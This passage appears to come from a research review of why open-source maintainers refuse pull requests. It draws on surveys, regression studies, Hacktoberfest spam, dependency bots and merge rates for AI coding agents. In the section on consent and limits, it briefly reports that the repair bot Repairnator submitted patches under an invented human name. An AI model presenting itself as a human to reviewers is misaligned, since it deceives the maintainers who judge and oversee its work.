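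"Duplicate" can also hide a judgement about quality. Gousios and colleagues used "superseded" for a pull request replaced by a newer one that solved the problem better, and this was their largest group of refusals, at 18%. Counting all of these as technical refusals would bring the technical share to 31% and leave 35% for coordination. The lesson would then rest on a gap of four percentage points, and it would not hold if the unexplained closures were all technical too.

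The final reasons for refusal also understate how much trouble defects cause during review. A maintainer who finds a bug can ask for a correction, and if the contributor makes it, the pull request gets merged and never appears in a study of refusals. If the contributor gives up, as many did in the study by Khatoonabadi and colleagues, the pull request may count as abandoned instead. Revision can't fix a duplicate, so duplicates end up among the refusals. These researchers also generally didn't check how often maintainers accepted changes with the same flaws, a limitation Pantiuchina and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

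The evidence suggests that correct code was often not enough, not that code quality hardly mattered. In the 2014 sample, about four in five of the refusals with a clear reason were for something other than faulty code or failing tests. Contributors could have avoided many of these only by finding out what others were working on and what the maintainers wanted, ideally before writing anything.

Zhu and colleagues had a similar experience when they became contributors. They built software to find useful changes in one version of a project that were missing from another, and two of them judged 86% of a sample of its suggestions worth adopting. They submitted 73 pull requests. At the time of writing, projects had merged three, and the rest were still under review or discussion. GitHub's abuse protection had also restricted the researchers' accounts.

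### What refusal did to contributors

In the 2018 survey, 32.6% of quasi-contributors disagreed with the refusal, and 30.3% said it had discouraged or prevented them from sending more pull requests. Of the 105 people who disagreed, 62 (59%) said this, compared with 37 (17%) of the 215 who agreed. The paper's text gives 62 of 99 instead of 62 of 105, but in its table 99 is the total number of people who said so, whether or not they disagreed.

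Whether people disagreed depended heavily on the reason they thought they had been refused for.

| Reason, according to the contributor | People who gave it | Share who disagreed with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | 6 | 83% |
| Lack of interest from maintainers | 25 | 72% |
| Don't know | 13 | 69% |
| Different vision or opinion | 45 | 60% |
| Change not needed | 37 | 22% |
| Duplicate or superseded | 52 | 13% |
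| Not the best solution | 24 | 8% |
| Guidelines not followed | 6 | 0% |

Contributors mostly accepted a refusal when they could see the reason, even if it was a weakness in their own work. They objected when they didn't know the reason or thought nobody had cared. Reactions differed between "not needed" and "different vision", although in both cases the project didn't want the change. Some of the people who wrote "not needed" had apparently come to agree with the maintainers.

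This doesn't prove that better explanations reduce disagreement. Someone who already resents a refusal may be quicker to call it bureaucracy, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey.

Contributors' later behavior is consistent with the survey. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* measures how often contributors to three large projects sent another pull request. In Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, they did so after 85.6% of acceptances and 73.0% of refusals. The figures were 83.9% and 69.2% in Rails, and 95.5% and 88.2% in Kubernetes. Refusal may not be the cause of the gap, since people with little time or skill might both get refused more and leave sooner. The figures also give extra weight to regulars, who send many pull requests each, so they probably overstate how many strangers come back.

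The finding that 85% of quasi-contributors tried only once is biased in the other direction, because anyone who returned after a refusal and had a change accepted no longer counts as a quasi-contributor.

Losing a contributor doesn't always hurt a project, since maintainers save time if that person would only have sent more unwanted changes. But maintainers can't tell much about someone's ability from a change they refused as a duplicate. Someone who independently wrote the same fix as a regular contributor is probably worth keeping.

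### How to refuse

The survey suggests giving a short reason that the contributor can check, such as a link to the pull request that already solved the problem or to the plan the change conflicts with. This takes a minute or two, whereas a friendly but vague reply leaves the contributor unsure why the pull request was refused. Maintainers' tone seems to have been a smaller problem. Papadakis and colleagues judged only about 3% of the conversations in Scapy's refused pull requests to be negative, and 88.8% of the quasi-contributors found their comments from maintainers constructive.

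It also makes sense for maintainers to decide whether the project wants a change before they review the code. In Scapy, refusing an unnecessary change took three comments on average, compared with seven when the problem was in the code and ten when it was with the contributor, such as being unable to make corrections. A maintainer who asks for several rounds of fixes and then decides that the feature doesn't belong in the project has wasted the contributor's time as well as their own.

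Projects can prevent some refusals by publishing their plans and rules. Steinmacher and colleagues recommend a clear roadmap, and Papadakis and colleagues trace many misunderstandings of the guidelines to missing or outdated instructions. A roadmap won't stop two people from fixing the same bug in the same week, so contributors also have to announce what they are working on.

Maintainers who use part of a refused change should say so and credit the sender. Thirteen quasi-contributors said that maintainers had turned down their pull request and then implemented the idea themselves, and ten of them disagreed with the refusal. Papadakis and colleagues found many "false rejections" in Scapy, where maintainers had added some or all of the code by another route and closed the original pull request. If maintainers leave no comment, the sender may see only that the pull request was closed.

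Leaving an unwanted pull request open mostly postpones the refusal, though it may feel kinder. In the three projects with records of later contributions, a pull request became more likely to be refused than accepted after 28 days in Ansible, 25 in Kubernetes and five in Rails. If the maintainer has already decided to refuse it, an early answer at least saves the contributor from updating code the project will never use.

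## How do maintainers judge a change that nobody specified?

When nobody has specified a change, maintainers mostly work out the specification as they review. The issue list may show what problem the change addresses and who else has it. The documentation sets out what the project promises its users, the tests record how the code behaves now, and closed issues and rejected pull requests show what maintainers have already decided. Maintainers have to ask the contributor about anything else.

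*Let's Talk About It* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) examines all 423 comments on 20 pull requests, each from a different project and with at least nine comments. It also draws on interviews with 47 GitHub users. Reviewers questioned both whether the project should solve the problem and whether the code was a good way to solve it. Maintainers refused eight of the ten pull requests where reviewers doubted that the project should solve the problem, and disagreed among themselves about the other two. In four discussions, they wouldn't continue until the sender described a specific use for the change.

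Open-source projects tend not to have formal requirements documents, so people also use these arguments to decide what a project is for. However, the sample was chosen to exclude ordinary pull requests. Pull requests in the larger collection it came from averaged 2.6 comments, so maintainers probably answer most of these questions without writing anything down.

### Five questions, roughly from cheap to expensive

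A reviewer's doubts about an unrequested change mostly come down to five questions.

| Question | Where to find evidence | When the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem real? | A failing example, error logs, reports from other users | Nobody can reproduce the problem or describe a use for the change |
| Does the project want it solved? | Statements of scope, the roadmap, earlier refusals | The project has already decided against it, or it belongs in another project |
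| Is this the smallest change that solves it? | The changed lines, existing options | An existing feature does the job, or the sender won't remove unrelated edits |
| Does existing behaviour survive? | Old and new tests, the documentation, programs that depend on the project | The change breaks something users rely on, and nobody can fix that cheaply |
| Who will maintain it? | Who knows this code, how the sender replies, the likely upkeep | No maintainer is willing to take it on |

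The order of the questions matters because any of them can end the review. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check whether the project wants a change and 40 minutes to check that it breaks nothing, and each check rules out 30% of changes. Doing the short check first takes 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 33 minutes on average, while doing the long one first takes 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 43.5 minutes.

The order is flexible. If a patch is for an operating system that none of the maintainers use, the question about upkeep may be the quickest to answer. For a spelling correction, a reviewer can answer all five questions at a glance.

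### A worked example: retries in an HTTP library

HTTP is the protocol programs use to request data from web servers. If the connection drops, the program must either retry the request or give up.

Suppose an outsider sends a pull request called "Add retries" to a small HTTP library. The description is one sentence about making programs more reliable, and there is no linked issue. The change covers 140 lines in six files. It adds a `retries` option, set to three by default, that repeats any request ending in a connection error, a timeout or an error response from the server. It also rewords the library's log messages.

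**Is the problem real?** The maintainer needs to know whether dropped connections cause trouble for users of this library. The issue list has two reports of the same failure. The library keeps connections open for reuse, and occasionally a server closes one just as the library sends a new request over it. The maintainer can reproduce this with a test server that drops the first connection and answers on the second.

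If the search had found nothing, the maintainer could have asked for a failing example and left the code unread until one arrived.

**Does the project want it solved?** The project might want part of this change. The documentation says the library sends requests and leaves decisions about errors to the calling program, which counts against the change. But in an issue closed three years ago, a maintainer refused automatic retries for requests that change data and offered to consider them for requests that only read data.

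If that maintainer had written a comment saying that retries belong in a separate package, a link to it would have been enough to close the pull request, perhaps five minutes after it was opened.

**Is this the smallest change that solves the problem?** The log messages have nothing to do with retries, so they should go. The maintainer also considers whether the library needs the retry option at all, since users can write their own retry loop in about six lines. A loop works for server errors and timeouts because the calling program can detect what went wrong. But it can't detect whether the library was reusing an old connection, which caused the two reported failures. This is a good reason for the library to handle dropped connections and leave the other errors to the caller.

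**Does existing behaviour stay the same?** It doesn't in the original version, where the default of three retries applies to every program that upgrades the library, even if its developers didn't ask for retries. A program with a 10-second timeout could now wait 40 seconds before reporting a failure. An overloaded server could receive four requests from each user instead of one, making the overload worse.

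The more serious problem is that a connection can drop after the server has carried out a request but before the reply arrives. Repeating a request to read a page does no harm, but repeating an order may place it twice.

The existing tests still pass because none of them checks how many requests the library sends. So the maintainer asks for zero retries by default, for retries only on requests that just read data (GET and HEAD), and for three new tests. With the default setting, the test server should receive one request. If the server always drops the connection and two retries are allowed, it should receive three. A request that places an order should reach the server only once, whatever the setting. If the contributor insists on retrying everything by default, the maintainer can end the review there.

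**Who will maintain it?** Anyone who later changes the connection code will have to keep the retry rule working, and users will probably ask for additions, such as a delay between attempts. This work is the upkeep, M, in the earlier model. The maintainer who wrote the connection code is willing to take on that work for the narrow version, and the sender has answered the question about repeated orders with a working test. If nobody had been willing to do it, the project could reasonably have declined the change, even though it is correct and useful.

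The maintainer might end up merging 30 lines plus tests. The new description would say that when a connection drops before any reply to a GET or HEAD request, the library repeats the request up to the chosen number of times (zero by default), then reports the original error. If someone had written this in an issue first, most of the review would have been unnecessary.

### What maintainers say they look for

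*Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 749 people who merge pull requests. The survey mainly targeted projects that had received at least one pull request every week in 2013. An open question about how they decide what to accept was answered by 324 respondents. They mentioned code quality most often, followed by whether the change fits the project's goals and technical design, and whether it has tests and passes them. The sender's track record ranked low.

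Track record mattered more for deciding what to review first. One maintainer wrote, "If I know the person, they get high priority. Sorry, strangers." Others started with urgent fixes, short changes, or the oldest pull request, and 18% had no system. Unannounced changes could also take longer to decide on, because the discussion that would normally come beforehand had to happen during the review.

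People aren't always good at describing their own decisions. When the same maintainers chose from a list their top three reasons for refusing changes, 85% included poor technical quality, far more than the discussions in refused pull requests suggest. *Beyond the Code Itself* (Ford et al., 2019) tracked programmers' eyes while they judged pull requests. They spent most of the time on the code, but they looked at social information about the sender more than they recalled afterwards.

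### What predicts a merge

Two large studies compare maintainers' decisions with what GitHub records about each pull request. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) covers 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects. *Pull Request Decisions Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset of 3,347,937 pull requests from 11,230 projects, with data on nearly every measurable factor that earlier research had linked to acceptance.

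Both used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a merge when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the chance of a merge divided by the chance of a refusal. A 72% chance, the average in the 2014 data, gives odds of about 2.6. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 5.2, or a chance of 84%.

The table compares the 2014 results with the later study's results for pull requests that someone other than the sender closed or merged. The later odds ratios come from the study's preprint, *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021). For quantities such as the number of lines, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

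| Factor | Odds ratio, Tsay and colleagues | Effect on a 72% chance | Odds ratio, *Pull Request Decision Explained* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes tests | 1.17 | 75% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| More lines changed | 0.74 | 66% | 1.00 (not significant) |
| More files changed | 0.93 | 71% | 0.91 |
| More earlier activity in the project | 1.36 | 78% | 1.10 |
| Sender follows the maintainer on GitHub | 2.87 | 88% | 1.01 (not significant) |
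| Sender is a project member | 1.64 | 81% | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Comments | 0.45 | 54% | 0.50 |

The studies didn't measure everything the same way. For example, the 2014 study counted comments, while the later one recorded only whether there were any. But the differences are large enough to matter.

In the 2014 study, the strongest predictor of a merge is that the sender follows the maintainer on GitHub, but following has no visible effect in the later figures. This may be because the 2014 study includes pull requests that project members sent and merged themselves. In the later dataset, senders closed or merged 43.6% of all pull requests. Some senders may also have started following a maintainer only after their code was accepted, since the 2014 study doesn't list following among the factors fixed before the decision. The 2014 result is therefore weak evidence that maintainers favour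 their followers.

Size also seems to stop mattering in the later study, but I'm cautious about that result for a different reason. The model also includes how long each pull request stayed open and how many commits it contained.

If maintainers refuse large changes because they take too long to review, much of the effect of size won't show up in a model that already accounts for time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pull Requests in Partially Distributed BizDevOps Teams* (2021), company developers did report that larger pull requests were more tiring and slower to approve.

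In the later study, the strongest predictors of whether a pull request is merged come from the review itself. When someone other than the contributor makes the decision, how long the pull request stays open accounts for 43% of the variation the model explains, and whether it has comments accounts for another 25%. Projects merged 93.3% of these pull requests when nobody had commented and 82.1% when somebody had. The comments may not cause the refusals, since a maintainer with no doubts has little reason to write one.

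Zhang and colleagues found that pull requests that started with more commits were less likely to succeed, while those that ended with more were more likely to. Their explanation is that the early commits reflect the size of the change, while the later ones show the contributor responding to reviewers.

Among factors concerning the code itself, failed CI checks stand out. For pull requests with CI, the share of failed builds has an odds ratio of 0.65 for acceptance and accounts for 18% of the explained variation. That odds ratio would lower a 72% chance of acceptance to about 63%.

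Neither study measures whether the project wanted the change. Zhang and colleagues had to drop whether a pull request fixed a bug as a factor, because that information was missing for 99.3% of pull requests. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the models about the first two of the five questions, whose answers often determine whether maintainers accept an unrequested change.

### Why some signals are worth more than others

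A review signal is informative when it is hard to produce without the quality it stands for. Tsay and colleagues use this to explain why earlier participation in a project might count for more than following a maintainer. Participation requires discussions, bug reports or code, whereas anyone can follow someone with one click. In their data, a long discussion greatly reduced a stranger's chance of a merge but had almost no effect for people who had already been very active in the project.

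A signal's usefulness depends on how much more often good changes show it than bad ones do. Placing a burden on contributors isn't enough by itself. If a project made everyone wait a week before submitting, careless contributors could wait as easily as careful ones.

Suppose a quarter of the patches from strangers are worth merging, so the odds that a patch is good are 1 to 3. Suppose 60% of the good patches and 10% of the bad ones come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The test is six times as common among good patches, so seeing one raises the odds to 6 to 3, a 67% chance. Now suppose such tests become so easy to write that half of the bad patches have one too. The same test then raises the chance only from 25% to 29%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any signal.

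The sender normally has to reproduce the problem to write a test that fails without the patch. A test that only confirms whatever the new code does takes much less understanding. The 2014 study couldn't distinguish between the two, because it counted a pull request as including tests if it changed any file with "test" in its path or name. This may partly explain why tests had such a small effect in the data, although maintainers say they value them.

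One maintainer in the survey by Gousios and colleagues thought that people who describe their change clearly have usually put more thought into it. Length is a poor substitute for clarity, and it had no significant effect in the later study when someone other than the sender made the decision. A useful description includes details the sender could know only from having the problem, such as the exact error and when it occurs. Some good changes still come with poor descriptions. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Storey and Bacchelli, 2016), a survey of 645 contributors, found that explaining the reasons for a change was one of their main difficulties.

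A short fix for a difficult bug usually means that the sender found the cause and left everything else alone. A short change is easy to produce when the task is trivial, so maintainers can't learn much about the sender from it. They still have reason to prefer small changes, which take less time to check.

**Replies.** A specific answer to a maintainer's question is strong evidence that the sender understands the code. In the retry example, the sender could hardly have answered the question about repeated orders otherwise. But the maintainer gets this evidence only after reading the change and thinking of a good question. Some senders never answer, and maintainers in the 2015 survey complained about "hit and run" pull requests.

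A track record of accepted work takes a long time to build, and it helps maintainers judge whether the contributor will be around for later problems. It is less useful for judging a different kind of work, and first-time contributors have no record in the project. Maintainers can look at their other projects, but this takes time.

People also adjust their behaviour when they know what others look at. *Social Coding in GitHub* (Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues, 2012) found in interviews that developers wrote clearer code and commit messages because they expected an audience. This made their work easier to review, but also made tidy presentation somewhat less useful for telling developers apart.

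### Is it fair to judge the sender?

The main objection to using track record and other social signals is that two people can send the same code and get different answers. *Gender Differences and Bias in Open Source* (Terrell et al., 2017) found that projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's overall, but accepted men's more often among outsiders whose gender was identifiable. This reversal is hard to explain by code quality alone, although people who make their gender visible may differ from others in ways the data don't show.

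In the preprint's figures for pull requests judged by someone other than the submitter, gender accounts for only about 0.5% of the explained variation. This suggests that gender doesn't decide most pull requests, but a small average effect can still be a real disadvantage for the people it affects.

The evidence on newcomers is mixed. In the 2014 data, people with earlier activity in the project did better, but in the preprint's figures, a sender's first pull request does no worse than others when someone other than the sender makes the decision. Gousios and colleagues cite research by Baysal and colleagues in which casual contributors received preferential treatment, probably because they sent smaller changes. In the long discussions that Tsay and colleagues read, maintainers often thanked newcomers and apologised for delays. They also sometimes wrote an alternative solution for a newcomer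 when they would only have suggested one to an experienced contributor.

These studies may miss the most common disadvantage strangers face, which is being ignored. Both large datasets contain only closed pull requests, so a stranger's patch left open without review doesn't count as a refusal. If maintainers treat everyone equally once a review begins but review patches from people they know first, acceptance rates will make the process look fairer than it is.

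Maintainers can argue that they need shortcuts because they don't have time to read everything. That is a good reason to use signals that help answer one of the five questions. For example, someone who has fixed their own bugs in the past is more likely to do so again, which matters for upkeep. Lack of time doesn't justify using gender, which doesn't help answer any of the questions.

A contributor's track record is also a better reason to read one patch before another than to refuse a patch. Suppose a regular contributor's patches are worth merging 75% of the time and a stranger's 25%. If both include the kind of test described above, which multiplies the odds by six, the chances become 95% and 67%. The test narrows the gap from 50 percentage points to 28, so a maintainer who refuses the stranger's patch without looking at the test ignores strong evidence. But the stranger's patch needs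 a good test just to come close to the chance that the regular contributor's has without one.

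## What did Hacktoberfest and dependency bots teach about volume?

Even the quickest of those five questions takes some time, so many unrequested changes can cause trouble together even when each one is easy to refuse. Maintainers dealt with large numbers of changes before coding agents arrived. During Hacktoberfest in 2020, thousands of people sent trivial pull requests to earn a free T-shirt. Dependency bots have sent millions of pull requests, but mostly to projects that had installed them.

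### A T-shirt for four pull requests

The cloud-hosting company DigitalOcean has run Hacktoberfest every October since 2014 to draw newcomers into open source. In 2020, anyone who made four valid pull requests could choose between a T-shirt and a planted tree, and DigitalOcean (2020) planned for 70,000 shirts. The pull requests could go to any public project on GitHub, even if its maintainers had never heard of the event. Each one counted unless a maintainer labelled it as spam or invalid within a set period, so ignoring it helped the sender earn a reward.

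That year, a YouTube video showed people how to make minimal pull requests. In *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, Phoebe Quincy, who led the programme at DigitalOcean, says people added useless comments to code and incorrect punctuation to documentation. Some set up fake repositories and approved their friends' changes there.

Before October began, the maintainers of the HTML standard had closed 11 spam pull requests in a day, and more were arriving at about four an hour. One added the heading "Great Work" to the project's introductory page. The maintainers could recognize a change like this as spam in seconds, but they also had to label each pull request, lock its discussion and report the sender. Each pull request could also notify the repository's 485 watchers, so 11 could produce more than 5,000 notifications.

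DeVault (2020), in *Spamtoberfest*, called Hacktoberfest a denial-of-service attack, which normally means flooding a computer system with traffic until it stops working. DeVault, who runs a competitor to GitHub, blamed both GitHub and the event's organiser, DigitalOcean. But DigitalOcean also said that there were more poor contributions between 30 September and 3 October than it or GitHub had seen before.

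Asking people to behave better had already failed once, in 2018. DigitalOcean published quality standards and added a section for beginners that year, but pull requests labelled invalid rose from 1,861 in 2017 (0.8% of the total) to 11,083 (2.7%), according to its own report (DigitalOcean, 2018).

### What changed when projects had to opt in

On 3 October 2020, DigitalOcean changed the Hacktoberfest rules so that a pull request counted only if a maintainer labelled it as accepted, or if the project had opted in and a maintainer merged or approved the change. Pull requests that maintainers ignored no longer counted. Many maintainers were happy to take part once they had a choice. The number of opted-in projects rose from about 2,000 to 63,000 by the end of the month.

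The organiser counted 114,944 qualifying pull requests in the three days or so before the change, or about 38,000 a day, and about 269,000 in the four weeks after it, or roughly 9,000 a day. These figures overstate the drop in submissions, because early pull requests qualified unless they were labelled spam, while later ones needed a maintainer's approval. There was probably also a rush at the start, since people could stop after four pull requests.

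Maintainers labelled only 9,598 of the year's 621,104 pull requests as spam or invalid, about 1.5%. The true share must be higher, because labelling took work and did little except stop the contributor from earning a T-shirt. Another 172,599 pull requests went to projects that had not opted in. Some of these were probably ordinary work that participants would have sent anyway, but they show that the new opt-in rule removed the reward without preventing anyone from sending a pull request.

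The later years give some idea of how much the reward mattered.

| Year | People registered | Contributions counted | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 169,886 | about 384,000 | Opt-in from 3 October |
| 2021 | over 141,000 | 294,451 | Opt-in all month, less emphasis on the T-shirt |
| 2022 | 146,891 | 335,000 | |
| 2023 | 98,855 | 118,469 | No T-shirt |
| 2025 | 56,768 | 87,929 | Six pull requests required instead of four |

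Between 2022 and 2023, registrations fell by a third and contributions by almost two thirds. Many people seem to have been contributing to get the shirt, though other things may also have changed. The 2023 figures come from a summary of DigitalOcean's announcement on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, and the 2025 figures come from Plushcap's *Hacktoberfest 2025 Comes to a Close*.

It is harder to say how much the quality improved. Quincy (2021), in *Hactoberfest 2021 recap*, reports that maintainers saw less spam and better contributions, but gives no spam count to compare with 2020. DigitalOcean also had an incentive to report improvement because its reputation had suffered.

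One maintainer's experience supports the claim. *Hacktoberfest 2020* (Peter, 2020) describes opting in with bat, a command-line tool for displaying files, and opening three issues with ideas and instructions for beginners. The project received 129 pull requests, rejected three and got no spam. Most of the pull requests were small, such as new tests or documentation updates, and Peter spent somewhat more time than usual on each first-time contributor. But the project had described the work it wanted in advance, so the changes were largely solicited. Maintainers who prepare that carefully may also get better results from any event.

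Some people who came for Hacktoberfest stayed. Ouf and Guizani studied newcomers who made at least three commits. They found that 10.6% of those who arrived through Hacktoberfest or a similar event called 24 Pull Requests later joined the core group, compared with 9.6% of those who came on their own. Most of the event newcomers (61%) started with a burst of activity that soon faded.

### Why a dependency bot's changes are easier to judge

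When a new version of a library comes out, a dependency bot changes the version number in the project's list of dependencies, say from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5, and opens a pull request. CI then runs the project's tests with the new version. Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, also checks a database of known security flaws and proposes an update when a project uses an affected version.

Most of the five questions about an unrequested change are easy to answer for a dependency bot's update. The new version exists, the project asked for updates by installing the bot, and the change is often a single line. The new version usually needs no more upkeep than the old one. The maintainer mainly has to find out whether the update breaks existing behaviour, and the project's tests are designed to check that.

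Dependency bots' pull requests don't always succeed, because one changed line can bring in thousands of lines of somebody else's new code. For *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 had received pull requests from a bot called Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when a library was out of date, and the rest used neither. About a quarter of the bot's pull requests failed their CI builds. Developers in the Greenkeeper group also returned a library to an older version about once for every six upgrades, typically after two or three days.

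Even so, projects with the bot upgraded their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool. Projects with only the badge upgraded 1.4 times as often, though a badge sends no notifications and proposes no code. Projects that install either tool may already care more about updates, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. But the small gap between the bot and the badge suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on interrupting anyone.

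### How many of the bots' changes did projects merge?

Projects merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. In a much larger collection of 20.6 million pull requests created on GitHub between January 2019 and May 2020, projects merged bots' pull requests less often than people's.

| | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 13.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Merged | 72.5% | 37.4% |
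| Average wait for a person's first response | 13 minutes | 12.3 hours |
| Average wait for a person to merge it | 14 minutes | 10.1 hours |
| Received comments from people | 23.4% | 2.2% |

The waiting times for people's pull requests seem far too short for strangers' patches. They probably cover many pull requests that developers merged themselves or asked a nearby colleague to review, which a bot can't do. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) reports that when researchers gave a student team a bot that tidied up code, few members felt responsible for reviewing its pull requests.

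A low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers disliked the changes. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, by Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, examined 13,003 security updates that projects had merged or closed. The projects had merged 65.4% of them, half of those within about a day. The researchers then read the discussions under nearly all of the others to find out why they were closed.

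| Reason for not merging | Share of unmerged updates |
|---|---|
| A newer update replaced it | 50.8% |
| The project had already updated the library | 30.1% |
| The project no longer used the library | 6.6% |
| Another library's requirements prevented the update | 6.4% |
| Tests failed | 3.2% |
| Other or unknown | 2.9% |

Dependabot closed about 94% of these pull requests. People closed the remaining 6%, which is only about 2% of all the security updates that had been merged or closed. But maintainers may have ignored some of the updates Dependabot closed until newer ones replaced them. When a developer updated the library by hand, the bot may still have helped by pointing out the problem.

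This makes bots' merge rates hard to compare with those of people or agents. People don't normally replace their own fixes with better ones a week later. The Greenkeeper and Dependabot results aren't directly comparable either, because the Greenkeeper results cover all kinds of updates, while the Dependabot results cover only security fixes and exclude those still open.

### When useful changes become noise

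Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, interviewed 21 people who had maintained, contributed to or built bots for open-source projects. The interviewees generally valued bots for saving work, but 12 described them as a source of noise. Eight mentioned how often or when bots acted, five long-winded comments, and four unrequested actions.

Noise from bots made people miss important comments from colleagues, and it got worse as projects added more bots. One interviewee had worked on a project with 30 of them, each posting at its own pace. A bot could also be quiet for weeks and then post a flood of comments. For example, after a breakdown, a bot that closed inactive pull requests would post all the comments it had missed.

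Mirhosseini and Parnin heard similar complaints from Greenkeeper's users. Library authors sometimes released several versions within minutes to fix small mistakes, and every project using the library could then receive three to five pull requests in a row. Each was a legitimate update that the project had asked for in principle. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* also found that developers mentioned noise when they discussed adopting or removing such bots.

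Wessel and colleagues studied a small sample and recruited some participants from people who had posted about bots, so their study can't show how common these complaints are. It does show that a change can burden maintainers beyond the time they spend reviewing it.

### Consent, limits, grouping and an off switch

A bot called Orthographic Pedant searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and sent corrections to projects that hadn't asked for them. An interviewee told Wessel and colleagues that people mainly objected to the lack of permission. The bot was unwelcome even though it did only one thing and its changes were tiny. Its pull requests closely resemble the three spelling corrections that Neil closed years later.

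According to its documentation, the dependency bot Greenkeeper normally started watching a project's dependencies only after someone merged its initial pull request. A maintainer who wasn't interested had one pull request to deal with, whereas a maintainer during Hacktoberfest had to refuse every sender separately.

A project that has agreed to receive changes may still get more than it can review. Suppose a bot opens eight pull requests a week and the maintainers can review five. The backlog grows by three a week and reaches 156 after a year. If the bot is limited to four open pull requests, it has to wait for the maintainers whenever it reaches the limit, so it sends about five a week and the backlog never exceeds four.

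The bot in the student project worked this way for most of its 41-day trial. It opened one pull request a day for the first 11 days. After that it could open them more often on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but only while fewer than four were open, and it opened just three more. By the end, the team had accepted 10 of the 14 and the other four were still open, so the limit had stopped the bot from adding to work the team wasn't doing. When Greenkeeper closed in 2020, it recommended Snyk, a service that also limits the number of open pull requests. GitHub lets projects choose whether Dependabot looks for new versions daily, weekly or monthly.

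Several Greenkeeper users wanted many updates grouped into one pull request. Grouping reduces interruptions but makes a failure harder to trace. If each update has a 24% chance of failing, as in Greenkeeper's builds, and failures are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one update in a group of five will fail. If each has a 2% chance, that falls to about 10%. Grouping therefore suits routine updates better than risky ones.

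A narrow scope also helps when a bot writes code. Repairnator, a research program from the late 2010s, monitored open-source Java projects for failed CI builds, tried to reproduce each failure, and searched for a change that made the tests pass. By late 2018, it had examined thousands of failed builds, and maintainers had merged only five of its patches. Repairnator submitted patches under an invented human name, so its record doesn't show how maintainers would have treated a bot that identified itself. Four of the people Wessel and colleagues interviewed described bots posing as developers as a problem.

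According to Wessel and colleagues, Wikipedia requires a bot to have "bot" in its username and a page explaining what it does, and any member of the community can turn it off at any time. Maintainers had no control this precise over Hacktoberfest spam. GitHub let them temporarily block new users, but this also kept out genuine newcomers, who then couldn't report bugs.

### Where the comparison with coding agents fails

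Maintainers who install a dependency bot know what kind of change they will get. A coding agent told to improve a project might correct a comment one day and redesign the project's data storage the next. Maintainers who agree to receive an agent's changes therefore know much less about what they are agreeing to, and they have to go back to asking whether they want each one.

A limit on the number of open pull requests also protects maintainers less when the changes are large. Four version updates may take a few minutes to review if the tests pass, but four changes of 500 lines each could take days. A project would need to limit the size or kind of change as well.

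Existing tests are also less useful for checking a new feature than a library update. A library update isn't supposed to change the project's behaviour, so a test that used to pass and now fails is a clear warning. A new feature changes behaviour on purpose, and the existing tests don't cover the new behaviour.

An off switch works for a bot with one account and one operator. Coding agents can work through the accounts of thousands of unconnected people, so they are more like Hacktoberfest's participants. DigitalOcean could change the reward for all of those participants overnight, but nobody has that power over everyone who points an agent at a stranger's project. The people using agents also have more varied motives than earning a T-shirt. Neil, for example, suspected that his sender wanted something to put on a CV.

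The comparison works much better for an agent that the owners have installed for one job, such as updating libraries or repairing failed builds. They can give it a schedule, limit its open pull requests, list the files it may change, and turn it off if it becomes a nuisance. It could improve on the older bots by adapting the project's code when a new version of a library breaks it, though the maintainer would then have to review those code changes as well as the version number.

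## Are agents' pull requests rejected for the same reasons as people's?

A coding agent can attempt a much wider range of changes than a dependency bot, so its pull requests can fail in as many ways as a person's.

Pull requests from both agents and people are commonly rejected because somebody else had already done the work. Oversized changes and experiments that nobody meant to merge seem more common among agents' pull requests, though the evidence is very few cases. Many closures have no explanation, so it is harder to say how often problems with the agent's code were the reason.

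### What the AIDev dataset contains

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, Li and colleagues' collection of agentic pull requests. Researchers who study rejections mainly use its subset from repositories with more than 100 stars, because the full collection lacks comments, reviews and commits.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) gives merge rates for this subset, which ends in summer 2025. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a larger version that runs to October 2025.

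| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Merged | Pull requests in the larger version | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 35,521 | 82.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 23,496 | 50.8% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 6,172 | 55.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 4,059 | 52.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 1,942 | 65.4% |
| Google Jules | – | – | 487 | 58.1% |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% | 71,677 | 67.6% |

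Codex accounts for so much of the data that averages across agents mostly reflect Codex. Without it, the merge rate in the subset falls from 71.5% to 51%.

Yu and colleagues show that pooling data from different agents can reverse a result. Some commits have a line naming a co-author, often the agent. Across all agents, projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests with such a line and 77.5% of those without one. But Codex rarely adds the line and has a high merge rate. When Yu and colleagues excluded Codex, pull requests with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it.

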